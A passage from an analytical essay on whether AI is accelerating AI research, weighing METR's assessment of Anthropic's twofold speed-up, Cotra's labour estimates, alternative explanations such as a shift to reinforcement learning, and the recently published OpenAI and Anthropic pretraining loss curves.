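A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations of compute, the newest data was 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest. Measured together, newer recipes and data raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate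 gains.

The result supports Millidge for small models, but it may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a lot, whereas a large model can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. Many improvements to model design are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, so they don't help in a test this small. And the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, so some kinds of training text raise scores much more than others.

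If data plays a large role, the implications for acceleration are unclear. Almost all the text in these collections comes from the same crawl of the web, and filtering a fixed stock can improve it only so far. Cunningham and colleagues also think filtering gives a one-time boost. If past efficiency gains came from filtering this stock, r will be lower in future than the historical estimates suggest.

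On the other hand, AI could take over the search for better data early. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that many past improvements came from training models on different data and seeing which did best. Automated researchers could run thousands of these tests, as long as small training runs were informative. Progress from data may also depend less on huge training runs than progress from new designs does. Ho thinks AI might set off a software explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score.

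### Data better than people can produce

Data quality is probably a bigger obstacle than a shortage of text. Forethought points out that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and that better software, by definition, gets the same capability from less compute and data. Developers have improved data quality by filtering out bad text, paying experts to write out solutions, and turning existing software into practice tasks, but all of these methods draw on what people already know or have built. Once AIs are better at research than the best people, they will have to produce better data than any that exists.

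Today's models understand the Transformer well because they were trained on an enormous number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that deal with it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new design, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. AI could write its own tutorials and examples, but that takes computing power, and models trained only on synthetic text often do worse than those also trained on some human writing.

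Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, efficiency doubled in 6.8 months, then 5.4, then 4.3. If each doubling takes 50% longer, the times become 10.2, 8.1 and 6.5 months, and progress still accelerates. The author would be surprised if a lack of data made an explosion take more than twice as long.

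That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If making better data takes more resources with every step, the effect is the same as a higher β, and r falls. With λ = 1, raising β from 0.67 to 1 lowers r from 1.5 to 1, and the acceleration disappears. Forethought's best evidence against a large effect is that developers have been getting close to the limits of human data in many areas, perhaps without progress slowing down. This gives some support to the expectation of an explosion, but it is weak evidence of what happens far beyond those limits.

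Automatic checking is the most promising way to get past the limits of human data. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A model can attempt a programming problem hundreds of times while a program tests each attempt, and training can then reinforce the attempts that worked, including solutions no person ever wrote. Developers can also let a model think about a question for a long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help design the practice tasks too, a skill developers have only begun to learn.

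Millidge was more pessimistic in 2025. He argued that if developers have to build a separate training environment for every skill, models still lack people's general ability to learn, and covering all human skills this way would be slow and very expensive. AI research needs only some of those skills, but they include research taste, for which there is far less training data than for coding. Forethought suggests recording researchers' screens or building practice tasks for most parts of their work. But research ideas are harder to check than code, because testing one may take a large training run. A lack of computing power can therefore limit the supply of data on good judgement.

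## Has AI already sped up AI research? The evidence from Anthropic

If shortages of computing power and data limit research as much as some economists expect, a company whose researchers rely heavily on AI should not be progressing much faster than before. Until late 2026, outsiders could check this only against staff surveys and public benchmark scores. In November, METR published an assessment drawing on Anthropic's internal records. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. People who accept that figure still disagree about what caused the speed-up and whether the pace will keep rising.

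### Eleven weeks inside the company

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a news site, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list from METR, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

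Readers can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which matter most for judging whether progress will keep accelerating. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

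METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR admitted it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### What "twice as fast" means

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold gain in effective compute, as on Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's effective compute used to grow about 10-fold a year and now grows about 85-fold.

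The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges the rate to be about 2 and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

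Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks the public models alone would fit a single jump in spring 2026, when the much larger Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with the same pace before and after. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

Anthropic was more cautious in its public risk report in August, where it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in a confidential version that it was plausible the speed-up had already passed twofold, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

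Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. A company crosses it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the policy's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

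METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this could change soon.

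### From twofold progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Her calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

Cotra first assumes that better algorithms account for the whole speed-up, since training compute has not grown faster than before. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provide two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not account for all of the improvement.

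Second, she assumes that labour and experimental compute contribute equally to research and that each can partly replace the other (the Cobb-Douglas form, with ρ = 0). Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Since the pace had already been high for several months, Cotra suggests that the speed-up may now be about tenfold. She means that researchers would do ten days of work in one, which is more valuable than having ten times as many colleagues.

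These steps greatly magnify any error in the starting figure. The table below applies them to several of METR's estimates. It assumes that algorithms normally account for half of progress, that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and that algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple every year. The last two columns use Jones's law with λ = 1.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithmic progress due to AI | Labour speed-up at first | After six months, r = 2 | After six months, r = 1 |
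|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.7× | 3.8× | 5.4× |
| 1.9× | 2.4× | 6× | 13× | 29× |
| 2.9× | 4.0× | 16× | 87× | 460× |

Cotra's tenfold figure fits METR's central estimate if returns to research are high or the pace picked up only a few months ago. With r = 1, sustaining that pace for half a year would require labour to be 29 times as productive, which is hard to believe when AI can't yet do the most important work by itself. So if the pace has been this high for long, returns to research are probably higher than the lower estimates suggest, or something besides AI labour has helped.

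Anthropic's staff give a figure close to Cotra's. She reports that they now informally estimate their speed-up from internal models at about 12-fold, compared with an average of fourfold in a spring 2026 survey. Such answers deserve caution. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it criticized the size of a staff survey, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Outside estimates at the time were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6-fold, up from 1.4-fold at the start of the year.

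Code output suggests something in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every model implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

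The new evidence also conflicts with Anthropic's estimate in spring that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold speed-up of labour. If staff are now 12 times as fast and progress has doubled mostly because of AI, experiments limit research less than Anthropic believed.

### Where the extrapolation could break

Cotra expects researchers to get faster as the models improve, so that each advance brings the next one sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly says that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, may be less than a year away. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and got a slower schedule. In Todd's projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly all of that research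 is automated by the end of the year.

The extrapolation would fail if computing power started to limit research. In the earlier example with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, research effort could rise only 5.7-fold, however fast researchers became. If algorithms normally provide half of progress and hardware keeps growing as before, overall progress could reach at most about 3.4 times its old pace. That is higher than METR's estimate, so nobody would have seen the limit yet.

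It would also fail if the labour speed-up stopped growing. If r = 1 and AI made researchers six times as productive, as in the table, but then improved no further, algorithmic progress would start at 2.4 times its old pace, then slow to 1.5 times after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The company would keep the efficiency it had gained, but progress would gradually return to its old pace.

Another weak point is judgement, because METR's scores cover well-specified tasks and AI may be improving more slowly at deciding what to work on. Later in November, METR's capability update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and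 its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose research directions, that will limit how much faster work on everything else can help. However, these tasks test public models, and Anthropic's staff use stronger ones.

### One speed-up for each company

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help with research explains the break in Anthropic's trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger notes that the frontier of the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with the slope suddenly doubling between two roughly straight lines.

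Each company seems to have sped up only once, at different times. If AI assistance had added a second boost on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. The usual explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nobody credited coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't have the same cause.

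An industry's overall growth rate can change when a different company takes the lead, even if no company has changed its own pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows. METR avoids this problem by following a single company, but a change in that company's training method could also change the trend.

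Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the best evidence on how reinforcement learning changed the earlier trend. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then fitted each curve to only the early data and scored how well it predicted the following months. On three of the measures (the ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for older models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models.

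The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of machine-learning problems that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. We would expect this pattern if a new training method, rather than faster research in general, had caused the break. However, several curves with a steadily rising pace predicted the other three measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not rule out that progress had been speeding up all along.

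A shift to reinforcement learning would give a largely one-time gain, because a company that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from a tenth to a half can at most double it again. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks the share is already so high that another doubling may be impossible. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without buying more.

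One reply is that METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each part of training, so it could have noticed such a shift, and it still attributed most of the current pace to AI. It also allowed for non-AI causes in late 2025, when the break occurred. Both accounts could therefore be partly right, if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance sustained it. Another reply is that OpenAI may still be speeding up. Its researchers also use agents heavily, and its pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, which reinforcement learning can't easily explain because it comes later in training.

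Dprkay reaches an intermediate view by redrawing METR's graph. The scores of Anthropic's largest models fit quite well with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the old one. If the change in slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, the slope is 1.69 times the old one. Dprkay's best guess is that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2. The graph has few points and wide error bars, and dprkay accepts that the pattern might be noise. Hiring may also matter. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned it as a leading cause, and another preferred a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

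Outside readers have fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has sped up. To conclude that AI caused most of the speedup, they have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers how the finding should change views on two questions, how soon AI will automate research and whether progress will keep accelerating after it does. He changed his view a lot on the first, because AI already helps more than he had thought and is improving faster. On the second, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and changes his view of each by a different amount.

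Davidson now thinks the first stage of the loop, from a higher ECI score to more research labour, is much stronger than he previously thought. AI labour grew enormously while scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. But Cotra's tenfold speed-up, spread over a year's gain of 29 points, comes to only about 8% a point. That is close to the rate in the September calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated that research effort would have to rise about 15% a point for the loop to sustain itself. The METR assessment makes their face-value estimate of labour more believable, but the estimate is still below the threshold. The latest points may have been worth more than the average.

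In the second stage, more labour leads to more total research effort, though experiments could limit the gain. Davidson updates only slightly on this stage. In the first version of his post, he wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he said only that it counted against the most extreme of these views, which holds that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates.

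With ρ = −1 and equal weights, unlimited labour can at most double research effort. METR's central estimate requires AI to have made algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast, so ρ = −1 looks wrong unless the supply of experimental compute also sped up. With ρ = −0.4, the cap is 5.7-fold, and reaching 2.4 requires labour to speed up about tenfold, which matches Cotra's figure and the staff's. The evidence therefore can't distinguish a 5.7-fold cap on research speed from no cap.

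Davidson adds that the evidence also shows little about methods that work only in larger training runs, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, which reassures him a little. But METR was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

In the last stage, research effort raises the score further, by an amount that depends on how steeply returns diminish. Davidson considers this stage a bit stronger than he used to, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI getting easier to improve. He points out that if sceptics are right that AI labour did not produce the speed-up, the same research effort must have yielded more than anyone expected, unless other inputs, such as hiring or experimental compute, also grew faster. Such higher yields would make this stage stronger.

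This is a good argument, but it assumes that the higher yield will last. If nostalgebraist is right, research at Anthropic was unusually productive for a year because the company was scaling up a method that OpenAI had already shown to work. The yield would fall once that method was fully in use, and an average over that year would overstate r. Davidson takes the report as evidence for accelerating progress, but he calls the evidence far from overwhelming and says he is less convinced than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

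### A faster pace or a rising one

Scores can improve in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can jump and then rise at the old pace, say 15 points a year, as when a company releases a much larger model. The pace can increase once and then hold steady. Or the pace can keep increasing, which an intelligence explosion requires.

| Points gained in total | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
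|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Pace doubles once | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Pace doubles every year | 30 | 90 | 210 |

Anthropic has been at its new pace for about a year, which is too short to tell whether the pace doubled once or will keep doubling. METR's estimate of a 1.9x speed-up compares two straight lines, so it measures the average speed-up and doesn't test whether the pace is still rising. Dprkay suggests that the speed-up grew from 1.5x to 2x during 2026, which would mean the pace was rising, but this is based on a handful of recent models.

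Even if progress held steady at double its earlier pace, whether that pace would last depends on its cause. If AI labour caused the speedup, AI's contribution must have grown all year to offset increasingly hard problems, and it might keep growing. If the speedup came from shifting compute to reinforcement learning, the pace could level off or fall back once the company has no more compute to shift.

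Few forecasters expected this much so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In METR's 2025 survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and experienced forecasters put it at 8%. Anthropic's 1.9 and the 1.4 for all developers are both short of a tripling. But if AI caused most of the rise and its contribution is still growing, both probabilities look too low. If Anthropic has instead made a transition that each company can make only once, the 2025 forecasters may have been wrong about little more than the timing of one doubling.

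## What the laboratories' loss curves show

Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so they can't show which of the two has sped up. Pretraining loss excludes reinforcement learning and is the quantity that scaling laws predict, so a company's own loss curve is the most direct test of whether faster research is overcoming diminishing returns. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published their loss curves. Both curves steepened in 2026, OpenAI's much more sharply.

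### Thirteen base models

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures on 22 November. He wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure when they set safety standards and limits on development, and he meant the release as a first step (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

The data cover 13 base models (models as they come out of pretraining) since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The table converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct token. The first two losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site.

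| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that GPT-5.5 was not much better than GPT-4.5. The loss then fell by about 0.1 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, much more than it had fallen between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

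### From slope to effective compute

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the data, excluding the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

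If the power law holds with a fixed floor and exponent, then

yearly fall in loss = α × (L − L∞) × g

where g is the continuous growth rate of effective compute in pretraining (1.1 means tripling every year). If g stays the same, the yearly fall gets smaller, because less and less reducible loss remains. So the law predicts a gradual slowdown unless effective compute grows faster.

Dividing the recent fall by the earlier one removes α:

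recent g / earlier g = 7.1 × (earlier reducible loss / recent reducible loss)

The reducible loss was larger before the break, so the growth rate must have risen by more than a factor of 7.1. The exact factor depends on the floor, which OpenAI has not published. The table shows results for several possible floors, assuming a typical loss of 0.9 before the break and 0.8 since. The middle columns also assume α = 0.15.

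| Floor | Growth in effective compute before | Growth since | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× a year | 3.7× a year | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3× a year | 8× a year | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4× a year | 32× a year | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6× a year | 181× a year | 10.6 |

The floor hardly affects the ratio but strongly affects the growth factors, and a smaller α would raise all the growth factors. We can't read OpenAI's actual rate of progress from the chart.

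Efficiency gains of threefold a year and fivefold annual growth in training compute should have multiplied effective compute by about 15 a year. With a floor of 0.5, the pace since February has been about twice that rate, but the earlier pace was only a small fraction of it. On these assumptions, the main puzzle is why OpenAI's pretraining improved so little for three years.

### Problems with the measurement

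Some of that stagnation may not be real. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o's new way of splitting text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 in the old units, a noticeable drop from GPT-4's. The correction would make the break smaller, but a change made in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

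Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicted the same text, so a hard passage raises all the models' losses together.

A change in the training data would be more serious. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the share of code in that data as an example of the unglamorous decisions that improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share, its models would get better at predicting code, and the loss on this sample would exaggerate their general progress. AI also now writes much of the code at the leading companies. If the sample includes such code, newer models might predict it better because they trained on similar code rather than because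 they are more capable. OpenAI could test both possibilities by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on old text written by people.

### A larger run, a backlog or better research

If the fall is real, the total gain in effective compute it requires is modest, even though the growth rate rises eightfold or more. Going from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's takes about 11 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5 and α is 0.15, and between 3 and 36 times with the other floors in the table. A company that had bought chips for years without using them in a much larger pretraining run could get most of this gain from hardware.

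gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that something like this happened. The pseudonymous writer considers it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, very close to the break, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then use its spare computing power in a few overlapping steps. The writer doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

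Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall. If it is right, the average rate of decline over the whole period is more informative than either slope. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.149 in about 3.7 years. Assuming a loss floor of 0.5 and α = 0.15, effective compute grew only 2.3-fold a year. That average growth rate doesn't suggest that OpenAI has escaped diminishing returns, though it could hide a real change in the final months.

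OpenAI might instead have found a method with a better exponent, as the Transformer had compared with the LSTM. A steeper curve alone can't explain the break, because α would have to rise from 0.15 to more than 1. But the advantage of a better exponent grows with scale, so a company that switches to such a method at large scale gets the whole accumulated advantage at once. Suppose the new method has an α of 0.20, and the two methods would perform equally in a training run a thousandth the size of GPT-4.5's. At GPT-4.5's size, the new method would leave 29% less reducible loss. With a floor of 0.5, that would lower the loss from 0.876 to 0.766, very nearly that of GPT-6.2 Astra. After that, the loss would fall only a third faster than under the old method.

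AI-run research is a better explanation for the end of the curve than for the beginning. Researchers must have settled most of the design of the models released around February before the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models. Agents had more time to contribute to GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of agents, the number of experiments and the amount of code changed, and describes the agents' performance as uneven. The loss curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agents and how much from the backlog. The two may overlap, since agents could have helped find the faults that had held pretraining back.

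### Anthropic's curve as a comparison

A company without OpenAI's lost years would be a useful comparison. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki by publishing a chart of the losses of Anthropic's models. The table gives some of the values that 机器之心 read from the chart.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
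| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each company uses its own code as the test, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains. Claude's much lower losses therefore don't show that it predicts better than OpenAI's models. Percentage changes are a fairer comparison, though still a rough one, because the lowest achievable loss may differ between the two samples.

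| | Yearly fall before the break | Yearly fall since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (METR's fit) | 2% | 20% |
| Anthropic (Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then to November) | 7% | 18% |

By this rough calculation, the two companies have recently improved at about the same pace. OpenAI's break is larger mainly because its earlier progress was slower. According to Techkoll, METR reached a similar view after seeing Anthropic's data. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that OpenAI's flat years may explain part of the difference.

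The comparison supports gw's account of why OpenAI's break is so sharp. But a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why the fall in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up, by a factor of about 2.5 in percentage terms. A sudden increase in training compute is an unlikely cause. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心 adds that this includes models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the growth in capability. Anthropic still needs a lot of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that research can do without it.

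Anthropic's curve is therefore better evidence for AI-run research than OpenAI's, and it is consistent with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's work. But the acceleration depends heavily on a few unreleased models. From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, the loss fell by 0.013, about half the total fall since April. Companies often hold a finished model for weeks or months before releasing it, so plotting unreleased models beside released ones makes the latest progress look faster than it was.

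### What the next models should show

The explanations differ more about the future than about the past.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A one-time jump in compute | The fall slows once the spare chips are in use. Plotted against training compute, the new models lie on the old curve. |
| Two years of delayed research | The fall slows within a few releases, at OpenAI more than elsewhere. |
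| Changed data or test text | Loss on unrelated text falls much less than loss on the company's code. |
| A better exponent | Each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss than it used to. |
| AI-run research | The loss keeps falling this fast or faster at several companies, without faster growth in compute. |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would show directly how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. It would not separate the effect of human research from that of AI research, since both lower the loss at a given amount of compute.

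A straight line on the present chart would be a sign of acceleration. With a floor of 0.5 and α = 0.15, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year requires effective compute to grow 32-fold a year when the loss is 0.8 and 181-fold a year when it is 0.7. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the same rate through 2027, progress would therefore be superlinear. If the line flattened slightly, effective compute could still be growing steadily.

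Deliberate delays could make the results of this test harder to interpret. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If other companies do the same, the loss may fall more slowly in 2027 because of these delays rather than diminishing returns.

### Lower loss and higher capability

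Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The scores below, on Anthropic's index, the AECI, show how much difference reinforcement learning makes in OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
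| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses, meaning they predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The losses can be so close because many of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, and the company made its reasoning models by training existing base models further (AI Futures Project, *Making sense of OpenAI's models*). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

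Just as capability can rise while loss stays flat, loss can fall quickly without capability rising any faster, and this seems to have happened in 2026. On Epoch AI's public capability index, the frontier has advanced in a straight line since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. METR's capability index also shows no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, only 27 points more than o3, and some of those points must have come from reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough because the rate comes from a single pair of models, which may also have differed in their later training. The relationship between loss and score is also irregular among Anthropic's models. Going from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1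 lowered the loss by 0.002 and added 4.7 points, and going from 5.1 to 5.2 lowered it by 0.011 and added 4.8.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem at length. Improvements in this skill raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes. The balance between the two sources of progress may have shifted at OpenAI over time, with reinforcement learning driving capability while pretraining stagnated, and pretraining contributing more in 2026.

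METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. The hypothesis fits nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI's capability trend sped up only once, in 2024. If true, it would weaken the case that the break in loss marks the start of an intelligence explosion, because overall progress would have stayed linear while its source changed. Alternatively, today's benchmarks may not measure what a lower loss makes possible.

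### An avalanche in 2027

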